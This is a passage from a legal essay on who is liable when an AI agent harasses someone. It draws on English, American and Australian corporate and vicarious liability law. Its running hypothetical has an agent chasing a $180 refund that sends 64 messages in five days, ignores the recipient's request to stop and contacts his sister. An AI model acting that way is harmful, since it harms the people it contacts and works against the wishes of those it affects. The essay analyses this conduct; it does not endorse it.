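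Legislators could hold the absent operator liable under a "should have known" standard, like the one for developers in Hawley and Murphy's bill. Ohm went further and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, noting that the need to prove intent may limit criminal law. Both standards are easier to justify when applied to a business that designs agents and can test them than to a person in a small dispute. Imprisoning someone for failing to imagine what a new product might do would repeat the unfairness that the House of Lords saw in *Caldwell*.

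A better compromise might be a narrower offence, for operators who know that a target has asked for contact to stop and are able to halt the agent, but fail to do so within a reasonable time. This would remove the doubt about whether *Miller* extends to distress, and would not depend on what the operator foresaw at the outset. It would work only if stop requests reached a human, so legislators would also need to require agents to pass them on, and to fine operators or developers who disabled that function.

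Any federal version would need more support than Hawley's bill seemed to have at first. Roll Call reports that most other Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China, and that the Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments, which the president called "morally binding".

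## Corporate criminal liability

A company has no mind, so the law uses rules of attribution to treat a person's act or state of mind as the company's. In version C of the refund example, the operator is a company that runs the agent for 10,000 customers, and complaints are accumulating in its log. Suppose no employee decided to send the trader 64 messages and nobody has opened the log. A prosecutor then has to prove a state of mind that can be attributed to the company, or charge an offence that does not require one.

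English judges met a similar problem long before AI agents existed, when a billing system kept writing to a former customer.

### Ferguson v British Gas

Lisa Ferguson, a self-employed property investor, switched her gas supply from British Gas to npower on 25 May 2006. Lord Justice Jacob's judgment in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009) annexes her account of what followed. In August British Gas billed her £236.40, partly for gas supplied after she had left, and in September it threatened to disconnect her. It then sent a smaller bill for the period before the switch. She paid it, and British Gas confirmed in October that she owed nothing.

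A month later the company billed her £253.31 for the period after the switch. In a letter dated Christmas Day, it threatened disconnection and damage to her credit rating. On 2 January 2007 the head of debt wrote that British Gas was arranging legal action, would cut off her gas on or after 29 January, and would report her to a credit reference agency if she did not pay within ten days. In another letter, dated 5 January, the company acknowledged that she had left in May and told her to ignore an old reminder, but did not mention these threats. On 9 January it apologised and issued two bills for 28 pence each. On 18 January it demanded £253.31 again.

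Ferguson had telephoned, written repeatedly, complained to the energy watchdog and hired a solicitor. She later wrote twice to the chairman and received no reply. She sued under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, claiming £5,000 for distress and £5,000 for lost time and expenses. She said her main aim was to make British Gas take responsibility and stop blaming its information technology.

British Gas asked the court to strike out the claim, which means dismissing it without a trial. A judge refused, and the company appealed. The Court of Appeal had to assume that Ferguson could prove everything she alleged, and decide whether the claim could then succeed.

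The company argued that its conduct was not serious enough to be harassment, partly because the letters were computer-generated and Ferguson should therefore have taken them less seriously. Jacob replied that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer", that the company's system had at the very least allowed the letters to go out, and that a real person had to read them. Ferguson could not know whether the system would carry out its threats, and Jacob thought it must at times have seemed like "a monster machine out of control". He thought a jury or magistrates could reasonably find the conduct oppressive, and that a trading standards officer could properly prosecute a case like this.

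Jacob's remark about programmers fits a billing system better than an AI agent. Someone at British Gas presumably chose the wording of the threats and when to send them, but nobody at the company in version C chose the agent's messages. His point about the system is easier to apply to the agent because it depends on whose system it was, not on who wrote the words.

British Gas also argued that Ferguson had to identify a particular person, either someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" or an employee whose harassment made the company vicariously liable. All three judges refused to dismiss the claim on this ground. 5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* contrasts this with libel, where someone who accuses a company of malice must identify a directing mind.

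### What British Gas knew or ought to have known

Jacob first considered actual knowledge. He thought that a company must be taken to know what its employees know, even if top management has never heard of the case. On that view, British Gas knew about the letters. Whether it knew that they amounted to harassment was a separate question, which might depend on how often such things happened and how much senior managers knew about them. If managers knew that such things happened regularly and had decided that it was worth it, Jacob could imagine Ferguson proving actual knowledge. Because only British Gas could find out who knew what, he thought it should have to explain its state of knowledge once she had shown an arguable case.

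But Ferguson did not need to prove actual knowledge, since the Act also covers a person who "ought to know" that their conduct is harassment. On Jacob's reading, the company ought to have known if a reasonable person, told about the entire course of conduct and the victim's responses, would call it harassment. The company's private excuses are irrelevant under this test, and Jacob doubted that it could plead incompetence or argue that one part of the company did not know what another was doing. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009) points out that this test would make the knowledge of individual employees irrelevant.

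Lord Justice Lloyd was more cautious. He thought a court should first ask whether conduct in the course of a company's business counts as the company's own, even if no individual did or knew about all of it. Only then could the court decide what information to assume the reasonable person has. Lord Justice Sedley thought it would be remarkable if incorporation protected a company from liabilities that a human being could not evade.

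The ruling is useful to a prosecutor, but it is weak authority. The case was civil, and the judges decided only that it could go to trial. Jacob called his views on corporate liability provisional, because one of the court's assistants had found many relevant cases that the lawyers had not cited. British Gas settled before trial for an undisclosed sum, according to OUT-LAW's *Debt collection can be harassment*.

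Jacob and Sedley both said that the crime and the civil wrong have the same elements and differ only in the standard of proof. Their reading of "ought to know" could therefore apply in a criminal court. Jacob's suggestion that the company should explain what it knew would be harder to apply there, because the prosecution normally has to prove the defendant's state of mind.

### Kosar and Roberts

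Two years after *Ferguson*, a private prosecution established that a company can commit the criminal offence. Saika Kosar had accused Bank of Scotland, trading as Halifax, of harassment. In February 2010 a district judge in Manchester threw out the case, relying on section 7(5) of the Act, under which references to a person "in the context of the harassment of a person" mean an individual. He concluded that both the harasser and the victim had to be individuals.

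Silber held in the High Court that the subsection limits only who can be a victim. In English statutes, "person" includes a company unless the context shows otherwise, and he reasoned that Parliament would have used broader words if it had wanted to exclude companies as offenders. The bank did not take part in the appeal.

No verdict in the prosecution appears to have been published. Silber answered only the legal question, and Birkett Long's *Be aware* (2016) notes that the law report gives no background facts. *Kosar* is therefore clear authority that a company can be guilty, but it does not show what a prosecutor has to prove about the company's state of mind. The trader in the refund example can be a victim because a sole trader is an individual. If the trader had set up a limited company, that company could not be the victim, but a person who worked there and received the messages might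 be.

*Roberts v Bank of Scotland* (2013) is closer to the refund example because the customer actually owed money. Ms Roberts had exceeded her overdraft and credit limits, and the bank telephoned her 547 times. *'Bullying' bank ordered to pay up for harassing customer* (Connolly, 2013) dates the calls between December 2007 and May 2008, while *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal* (Information Rights and Wrongs) says they spanned a little more than a year. She repeatedly asked the bank to stop, but staff told her the calls would continue.

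The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £7,500. It accepted that the bank had good reason to write and telephone at first, but said there was "no possible justification" for continuing after a few attempts had received the same answer. The bank should have gone to court instead. Many of the calls were politely worded, as the refund agent's messages are, but the judges still found them intimidating and said that the bank could have been prosecuted. They also warned the bank to revise its systems and not treat damages for harassment as an operating cost.

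*Roberts* makes it difficult for the company in version C to rely on the $180 debt or the agent's politeness. The case is less helpful on the company's knowledge. The court thought the bank "must have been perfectly well aware" of its calls, and call-centre staff had heard the customer's objections, whereas in version C only the agent has heard from the trader. The agent sent about thirteen messages a day, compared with three calls a day in *Roberts* on the shorter of the two timelines, but for only five days.

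### The directing mind

English courts traditionally look for a person whose mind counts as the company's. In a 1915 shipping case, Viscount Haldane described this person as "the directing mind and will of the corporation". This person is usually a director or someone to whom the board has delegated its powers.

*Tesco v Nattrass*, decided in the early 1970s, shows how few people's state of mind counts as the company's. A Tesco store advertised a special offer on a poster but charged the normal price, because the manager had failed to check what staff had put on the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken reasonable precautions. The House of Lords held that the manager counted as another person because, although he ran the store, his mind was not treated as Tesco's.

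This approach favours large companies. The owner of a corner shop who puts up the wrong poster is its directing mind, but the directors of a supermarket chain never see the poster. In version C the directors are similarly uninvolved with the customer-support log, so the company would probably not be guilty.

Later judges have limited *Nattrass*. In *Tesco v Brent* (1993), a shop sold an 18-rated video to a 14-year-old, and Tesco argued that the company itself could not have known the buyer's age. The court held that the knowledge of the employee who made the sale was enough. Lord Justice Staughton could not believe that Parliament meant to convict a single-handed shopkeeper but acquit a large company. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), Lord Hoffmann explained that whose knowledge counts depends on the statute. He gave the example that authorising an employee to drive a lorry does not make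 a company guilty of manslaughter if the employee kills someone by driving recklessly.

Dyke concludes in *Dangerous minds* that the directing-mind argument survived *Ferguson* but is unlikely to succeed where a statute refers to actual or imputed knowledge and has no due-diligence defence. The 1997 Act is such a statute. But *Brent* does not solve the problem in version C, because in *Brent* a human at the till could look at the customer. If software had sold the video, the court would have had no employee's knowledge to rely on.

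### Senior managers and section 250

Parliament has now gone further than the courts. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, makes an organisation guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority (Wallace, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). This includes harassment, whereas the 2023 version applied only to listed economic crimes.

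According to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that influence matters more than job title. An engineer with a modest title who decides how all of the company's agents respond to stop requests might therefore qualify.

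Suppose the head of operations in version C reads the trader's complaint, sees that the agent is still running, and leaves it on because stopping it would reduce the company's income. That manager may well be guilty under the 1997 Act if the court treats the agent's messages as the manager's own conduct. This is less certain than for the individual in version B, because the company, not the manager, is the operator. If the manager is guilty, so is the company. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns that having good procedures would not give the company a defence.

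If the head of operations never opens the log, the "ought to know" test would depend on what the manager knew, which is nothing about the trader. The manager has not committed an offence, so there is no offence for section 250 to attribute to the company. Section 250 has no procedures defence, which makes it harsh on a careful company with one bad manager, but this does not help a prosecutor against a company whose managers avoid seeing the complaints.

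The UK has also created offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, which WFW lists among the earlier reforms. A company can defend itself against these by pointing to its procedures. If an offence of failing to prevent harassment followed the same model, a person connected with the company would still have to commit the underlying crime, so the offence may not suit version C.

### Employees' crimes in American law

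Under United States federal law, a corporation can be criminally liable even if no senior manager committed the offence. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), railway officials paid illegal rebates to a sugar company on its shipments. The Supreme Court held that Congress could make the railway criminally liable for the officials' actions. The Court reasoned that corporations already conducted most business, and that giving them immunity would remove the only effective means of controlling abuses.

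Courts now hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is junior or the company had told staff not to do such things. If a support worker in version C read the trader's plea, thought "good, they'll crack soon", and made the messages more frequent, the company could be guilty of federal stalking, assuming the messages caused substantial emotional distress.

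For a corporation to be criminally liable, an employee has to commit the crime. A support worker who closes a complaint without reading it properly has no intent to harass, and neither does an engineer who forgot to set a limit on messages. Federal stalking law requires that intent, and the AI agent cannot supply it because it is neither an employee nor a legal person.

### Collective knowledge

Some prosecutors have tried to prove that a company knew something by adding together what several employees knew. The main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank should have reported these withdrawals to the government but did not. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another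 and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved that instruction. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts and should not be able to plead ignorance just because no single employee understood the whole operation.

In version C, one employee might know that the agents have no message limit, another that they often ignore stop requests, and a third that this trader has complained. None of them knows that the company is harassing the trader, but a court that combined their knowledge might find that the company knows.

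Other courts have been reluctant to accept the theory. In a 2010 civil case, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected it as a way to prove that a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims. The court was concerned that a company could be liable for a lie even if no employee knew the statement was false.

The same year, in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America*, the highest court in Massachusetts held that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter based on the combined carelessness of several employees if none of them had been reckless individually. A nursing-home resident had died after leaving through the front door in her wheelchair and falling down the steps. She was supposed to wear a device that would have set off an alarm, but staff had dropped the instruction from her treatment records.

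The distinction between knowledge and blame makes sense. Facts can be added together, since two people who each know half of a telephone number have the whole number between them. But one employee who forgot to set a limit and another who was slow to answer an email do not together amount to someone who saw a serious risk and ignored it, let alone someone who wanted the trader to suffer. Even in *Bank of New England*, prosecutors had to prove separately that the bank had acted wilfully.

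Collective knowledge also has to come from what people know. If only the AI agent has read the complaints, a prosecutor would have to argue that data on a company's servers counts as part of the company's knowledge, which goes well beyond adding up what employees such as bank tellers knew.

### Australia's corporate culture provisions

Australia's federal Criminal Code takes a different approach, allowing prosecutors to prove a company's fault from its own organisation. Under section 12.3, an offence that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness can be attributed to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" it. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. A prosecutor can also show that the company had a corporate culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law in question, or that it failed to create and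 maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company as a whole or in the relevant part of it. This can include ordinary administrative choices. In version C, the company might pay bonuses based on how much money its agents recover, or employ people to answer its customers but nobody to answer the people its agents contact. If the trader's complaint goes unread because reading it is nobody's job, that is a company practice, even though no individual decided to ignore the trader.

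The most relevant Australian offence is using a carriage service to harass, under section 474.17, for which recklessness is enough. A prosecutor could argue that the company's practices tolerated harassment, without identifying anyone who had thought about the risk.

The company could reasonably argue that a poor complaints process is different from a culture of breaking section 474.17, and that a firm that never thought about harassment did not permit it. A court might accept these arguments if the company had received three complaints, but probably not if it had received three thousand.

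The company could also rely on section 12.2, which attributes the conduct part of an offence to a company when an "employee, agent or officer" carries it out. "Agent" means someone with legal authority to act for the company, which does not obviously include software. The prosecutor would have to argue that the employees who started and ran the service were using the internet through the software, much as Hardy used his telephone to redial. This argument is reasonable, but the corporate culture provisions do not supply it, because they deal with the company's state of mind and do not settle whose conduct the messages were.

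Section 12.4, which covers offences that require only negligence, is better suited to version C. It lets a court judge the company's conduct as a whole by adding together what its staff did, even if no individual was negligent. Evidence of the company's negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for passing information to the people who need it, and a log that nobody reads is a very clear example. But the prosecutor could not use this rule for section 474.17, which requires recklessness.

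Prosecutors have seldom relied on the corporate culture provisions, so there is little case law to show how much evidence they would need.

### When there is no human offence to attribute

The 2026 reform concerns when a company can also be guilty of "a crime committed by an individual", in the words of Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The American rule on employees' crimes also requires an individual offender, and the directing-mind test requires that offender to be a director or someone of similar standing. Collective knowledge relaxes the requirement slightly, since no single employee has to know everything, but it still depends on combining what people know.

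The rules on corporate criminal liability developed when companies could act only through people. A debt-collection firm needed staff to make 10,000 calls, and those employees heard people crying or shouting. Replacing those employees with AI agents removes most of the people whose knowledge a prosecutor could attribute to the firm. A company can therefore become harder to convict by automating its work, even if it treats people no better than before.

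The "ought to know" standard avoids this problem if Jacob's reading is right. The court can assume that the reasonable person knows about the 64 messages, the contact with the sister and the stop request on day two, without having to find an employee who knew all of this. A reasonable person would probably recognise this as harassment, provided the messages were oppressive enough. Lloyd's approach could lead to the same result, because an agent working for a paying customer is plainly part of the company's business.

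Jacob's test need not make the individual in version A guilty as well. A person can be unaware of what is in their agent's sent folder, but a company has no awareness apart from its staff, records and systems, so there is more reason to treat what is in its records as information it has.

The company's best reply is that Sedley's principle also supports its case. He objected to companies escaping liability that a human being could not. If the individual in version A is not guilty because the complaint reached only software, the company can argue that it is not guilty either. It could add that British Gas employees had read some of Ferguson's letters and apologised to her, and that Lloyd limited the background facts to those "known to British Gas".

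The prosecutor could answer that the two operators are in different positions. The individual went away for five days during one small dispute. The company runs this service every day, has received complaints from many people, and chose who would read them. An English court would probably find that the company ought to have known. But a criminal court could insist on a narrower reading, since Jacob's views were provisional.

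### What a complaints log would prove

A log of complaints from other people would show that the company's agents tend to persist after a refusal. If someone in authority read those complaints, they could support a finding of recklessness, but they would not prove that the company knew it was harassing this trader. The trader's own complaint is better evidence of that knowledge, especially if it includes the number of messages received.

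The record of who opened each complaint could matter as much as the complaint's contents. The following table assumes that the messages were serious enough to count as harassment and that nobody in the company wanted to cause distress.

| Method | Nobody opened the log | A support worker read the trader's complaint | A senior manager read it and left the agent running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing mind (UK) | Fails | Fails | Works only if the manager is senior enough to count as the company |
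| Section 250 (UK) | Fails | Fails | Works if the manager personally committed harassment |
| Employees' crimes (US federal law) | Fails | Fails for stalking, because the worker had no intent to harass | Fails for stalking, for the same reason |
| Collective knowledge (US) | Probably fails | May prove knowledge but not intent | May prove knowledge but not intent |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Possible, if ignoring complaints was normal practice | Stronger, if the worker had nobody to pass it to | Strong, because the manager's own recklessness may be enough |
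| "Ought to know", on Jacob's reading (England and Wales) | Probably works | Works | Works |

The most damaging evidence might be what people wrote after reading a complaint. Suppose a support worker tells the head of operations that 200 people this month have reported that messages continued after they asked for them to stop, and the head of operations replies, "recoveries are up, so leave it". Jacob thought Ferguson could prove actual knowledge in a very similar situation. In the United States, that reply would still not quite prove intent to harass, although one such as "that's why they pay" might.

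A well-kept log could also help the company. If it showed that staff read complaints within a day and stopped the agent each time, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a culture of tolerating harassment. Under section 250, good records might show that no senior manager had committed the offence, but they would not be a defence if a senior manager had committed it.

Companies may conclude that it is safer not to read their agents' logs. Under the rules that depend on a human offender, an unread log protects the company unless a prosecutor can prove wilful blindness. Under Jacob's reading, whether anyone read the log makes no difference. A prosecutor could prove most of the case from the trader's phone and inbox, which contain the messages and the stop request.

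The trader would still need someone to bring the case. Kosar had to prosecute the bank privately, and Ferguson risked her own money in a civil claim. Sedley thought that people should not have to risk their savings and homes this way, and that local public authorities should take the main responsibility for prosecuting corporate harassers.

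## Vicarious liability for an agent that is not a legal person

An employer may have to pay damages for harassment that it neither intended nor knew about. Suppose a shop owner tells an employee to recover $180 from a trader, then goes on holiday. The employee reads the trader's request to stop but keeps writing, sending 64 messages in five days. In England the trader could sue the owner, who is vicariously liable for many wrongs that staff commit at work. If the owner had used an AI agent, there would be no employee, and perhaps no wrong for which the owner could be liable.

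### A wrong, a relationship and a close connection

To establish vicarious liability, the claimant must show that someone committed a wrong, that this person was the defendant's employee or had a similar relationship with the defendant, and that the wrong was closely connected with the work. American law has much the same rule. In Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment".

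Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show what a close connection means. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the company liable for a petrol station worker who racially abused a customer, ordered him to leave, followed him to his car and assaulted him, ignoring a supervisor who told him to stop. In 2020 the same court held that Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. An employer can therefore be liable for an employee who disobeys orders, but is less likely to be liable for one acting on a private grudge.

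### Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied vicarious liability to harassment in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2006). William Majrowski, who coordinated clinical audits at a London hospital trust, sued the trust under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. He alleged that his manager was excessively critical and refused to talk to him, according to Thompsons' *Majrowski -v- Guy's & St Thomas' NHS Trust*. The case digest *Employer can be liable for Managers Harassment* records that the trust replied that Parliament had passed the Act to deal with stalkers and that vicarious liability would place too heavy a burden on employers.

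The judges held that the claim could go ahead. Lord Nicholls reasoned that every business creates some risk of harm, so it is fair for the business to pay when the harm occurs. A business can usually pay more easily than an employee can, and can spread the cost through insurance and prices. The prospect of paying also encourages it to prevent misconduct by its staff. Lord Nicholls thought these reasons applied equally to wrongs created by statute, unless the statute excluded vicarious liability.

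Other judges found the case harder, and Lord Carswell called the question "evenly balanced". They relied on a provision for Scotland that sets a time limit for harassment claims and mentions the "employer or principal" of the person responsible. Parliament evidently expected Scottish employers to be liable, and the judges concluded that it intended the same in England.

The resulting liability is strict. Discrimination law gives an employer a defence if it took reasonably practicable steps to prevent the harassment, but the 1997 Act does not, so even a careful employer is liable.

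The claimant must still identify a harasser. In *Daniels v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, which Garden Court Chambers' *Issue 14* (2006) summarises, the High Court required proof that at least one employee had pursued the course of conduct on two or more occasions, or that several had acted on a joint plan. One unpleasant remark from each of ten employees would not be enough unless they had planned it together.

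### Where an AI agent breaks the chain

The 1997 Act prohibits harassment by a "person", and an AI agent is not a person in law. It has no legal duties and nobody can sue it, so it cannot commit the wrong on which an employer's liability would depend. It is not an employee either. Only the close connection requirement would be easy to meet, since the refund agent sent every message to carry out its assigned task and not out of personal motives.

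Some legal scholars describe vicarious liability in a way that might seem to avoid this problem. *Torts in the House of Lords Again* (Stevens, 2006) contrasts two theories. Under the "servant's tort" theory, the employee commits the wrong and the employer is liable for it. Under the "master's tort" theory, the law treats the employee's words and actions as the employer's own. Stevens thought both theories led to the same result in *Majrowski*, but they differ for software. The servant's tort theory does not work for an AI agent, because the agent cannot commit a tort. Under the master's tort theory, a court might be able to attribute the agent's 64 messages to the operator.

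This would not help the trader much. The "ought to know" standard would still apply, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as having knowledge that a court could attribute along with the messages. The court would have to consider what the operator knew, which in version A was almost nothing. The master's tort theory also has little support today, as the legal academic Neil Foster noted in a reply to Stevens.

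American law deals with software more directly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. Comment e to section 1.04, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), rules out software as either principal or agent and classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* notes that the Restatement puts animals in the same category, citing a case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery.

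The comment describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell argues that the comment's drafters had simple automated programs in mind and that the law should recognise truly autonomous systems as persons. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would mainly protect the people who use them and deal with them. *AI Agents are not ready* disagrees, arguing that an AI agent has no single principal, because several companies and the user all shape its behaviour, and that the threat of liability cannot deter it.

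Treating AI agents as legal agents might protect careless operators. A person's liability for an agent's acts depends partly on how much control the person has over the agent. Kolt quotes a warning by Matthew Oliver, another legal scholar, that operators could therefore avoid liability by failing to control their programs. North Dakota's phrase "direct control" may create the same incentive.

### Why the word "agent" misleads

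Lord Herschell complained in an 1897 case that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent". Computer scientists use the word very broadly. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Kolt quotes, defines an agent as "just something that acts".

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care, and can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract. An AI agent can do some of the same work, but it cannot agree to the relationship or owe anyone a duty.

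Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, respond to calls to take the word "agent" in its legal sense. They argue that agency law gives engineers a useful list of problems to solve, but that it is a mistake to apply it directly to software. One such problem is how much an instruction authorizes. In their example, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a distant office by nine the next morning, and the assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because a reasonable person could believe the boss would want it.

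A human assistant told to recover $180 could likewise assume that the boss would want a second reminder. Few would assume that the boss would want them to contact the trader's sister after the trader had asked for the messages to stop.

### Software that speaks or decides for a business

Courts and tribunals have readily held businesses responsible for their software, but mainly because of the businesses' own conduct.

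The best-known example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. But the airline did not give these refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot".

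The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada was liable for its own negligent misrepresentation, not vicariously liable for the chatbot's actions, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

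The agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is a legal person, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and received only rejections. He sued Workday, not the employers. US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated the screening of applicants to Workday. Lin did not treat the software as anyone's agent.

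In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The claim is for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and it does not require proof of intent to discriminate. *Mobley* therefore shows how a company can be liable for its software's decisions, but it is little help to a claimant who must prove intent.

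In another case from May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge found that OpenAI had acted with neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is), noting that the company had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. If OpenAI had been vicariously liable for ChatGPT, as an employer is for an employee, its own precautions would not have been a defence.

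In a March 2026 case, a federal court temporarily barred a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, from using customers' Amazon accounts, according to PYMNTS. The agent acted on the customers' instructions and with their permission, but without Amazon's. The court treated the access as Perplexity's own, so it did not need to decide whether software can commit a wrong. The case then went to an appeals court.

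### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people who use them may escape liability. They suggest treating AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and holding the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

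Ayres and Balkin draw on two techniques that the law already uses. The first is to ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they actually intended. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and a human would be responsible as a principal is for an agent. The second is to replace the mental element. If a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to act reasonably instead. Any stricter standard that the law already imposes would still apply.

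Ayres and Balkin defend this by asking why the law ever considers a defendant's state of mind. They think the best reason is to protect human liberty, and they cite the concern in *Counterman* that fear of punishment deters lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They also argue that nobody should have a lighter duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. The shop owner whose employee sent the 64 messages would pay, so on this principle an owner who used software should pay too.

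### What happens to a claim that requires intent

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, not harassment. In a harassment claim that requires intent, their two techniques could lead to different results.

If a court ascribed an intention to the refund agent, it would start with what was foreseeable. The agent had received the request to stop but kept writing, and more distress was a foreseeable result. The court would presume that the agent intended this distress and hold the operator responsible, however careful the operator had been, which would come close to vicarious liability for software.

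Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers foreseeable results, but the existing rule they cite in support is narrower. American tort law treats people as intending a result if they know that it is certain, or substantially certain, to follow from their actions. Many foreseeable results are not nearly certain, so the presumption would extend the meaning of intention as well as apply it to software.

If a court instead replaced intent with reasonableness, it might ask whether the operator set a limit on messages, arranged to see complaints or checked on the agent during the five days. Ayres and Balkin favour this approach for rules that require a mental element. It is easier to defend because a careful operator, who has done nothing wrong, would not be liable.

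Either change would probably need legislation. A judge cannot simply read "intent to harass" as "failure to take reasonable care", especially in a criminal statute.

The change would also treat two similar people differently. Someone who types 64 messages, sincerely believing they are helpful, has no intent to harass and would win under a statute that requires intent. Someone whose agent sends the same messages could lose for being careless. Ayres and Balkin could reply that only the first person is exercising the freedom to speak. But many people will use agents to say things they have a right to say, such as asking for a refund, and they may stop if they could be held liable for whatever the agent adds.

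### Blame and the home user

A more basic objection is that harassment is a serious accusation. In *Majrowski*, Nicholls held that conduct counts as harassment only if it is grave enough to be a crime. Calling someone a harasser because their software lacked a message limit would misdescribe what they did. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues that criminal liability should resemble ordinary moral judgment and require that defendants were aware of what they were doing or risking. By that standard, the operator in version A does not deserve to be convicted.

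This objection is persuasive for criminal law but weaker for civil claims. Vicarious liability has never depended on the employer being to blame, and it compensates the victim without labelling the employer a harasser. A legislature could apply Ayres and Balkin's proposal to damages only and leave the criminal offences as they are.

Another objection is that Nicholls's reasons for making employers pay don't fit people who run agents at home. Those reasons depend on the employer being a business that profits from an activity, buys insurance and sets prices. An operator trying to recover a $180 refund has no customers to share the cost, and may know much less about the agent than its developer does. If a friend had chased the refund as a favour and sent too many messages, the operator would not normally be vicariously liable for the friend.

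People can be responsible for risks they create at home. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner would have to compensate anyone it harms. The researchers give companies and government agencies as examples of owners, but the analogy could extend to private individuals, since they own dogs too.

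Kolt suggests dividing responsibility more precisely by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For an agent that a person installs at home, the answer to both may be the developer, particularly if the agent came with no message limit. The developer would be harder to blame if the user had switched off a limit. With free software such as OpenClaw, there may be no company that could pay.

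### The three versions of the refund example

Under the existing rules, the operator in version A is not vicariously liable, because no person committed a wrong on their behalf. If courts ascribed intentions to AI agents, this operator would probably be liable. Under a reasonableness standard, the result is uncertain. Five days is a long time to leave an agent unchecked when it can write to anyone, but a new user who had received no warning might reasonably have expected it to send a few polite emails.

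Vicarious liability doesn't apply in version B either, although the operator may be directly liable for letting the agent continue. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would make the most difference here if the claim requires intent. The trader would have to prove only that a reasonable person who had seen the stop request would have halted the agent, not that the operator wanted the messages to cause distress. The objection about blame is weak here because this operator knew that the messages were unwelcome and could have stopped them.

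The company in version C has employees, so vicarious liability is possible. Under *Daniels*, though, the trader would have to find an employee who had personally pursued the harassment. A support worker who read the stop request and then restarted a stalled agent on two separate days might qualify, but one who closed a single complaint without reading it would not. If there is no such employee, the trader would have to rely on the company's direct liability for its own systems, as Ferguson did against British Gas.

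Ayres and Balkin's proposal would suit version C best. The company profits from the service and can insure against claims. If it raised prices to cover a $10,000 award, each of its 10,000 customers would pay a dollar more. It also had a log full of complaints, so it would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

The company is a legal person that has agreed to act for the customer who wanted the $180, so it may well be the customer's agent in the legal sense, as Workday may have been for employers. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for a wrong that they authorised or ratified (approved afterwards). A customer who asked only for a refund did not authorise harassment. But if the company forwarded the trader's stop request and the messages sent so far, and the customer replied "keep going", the customer could be liable too.

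## Civil claims and court orders that do not need intent

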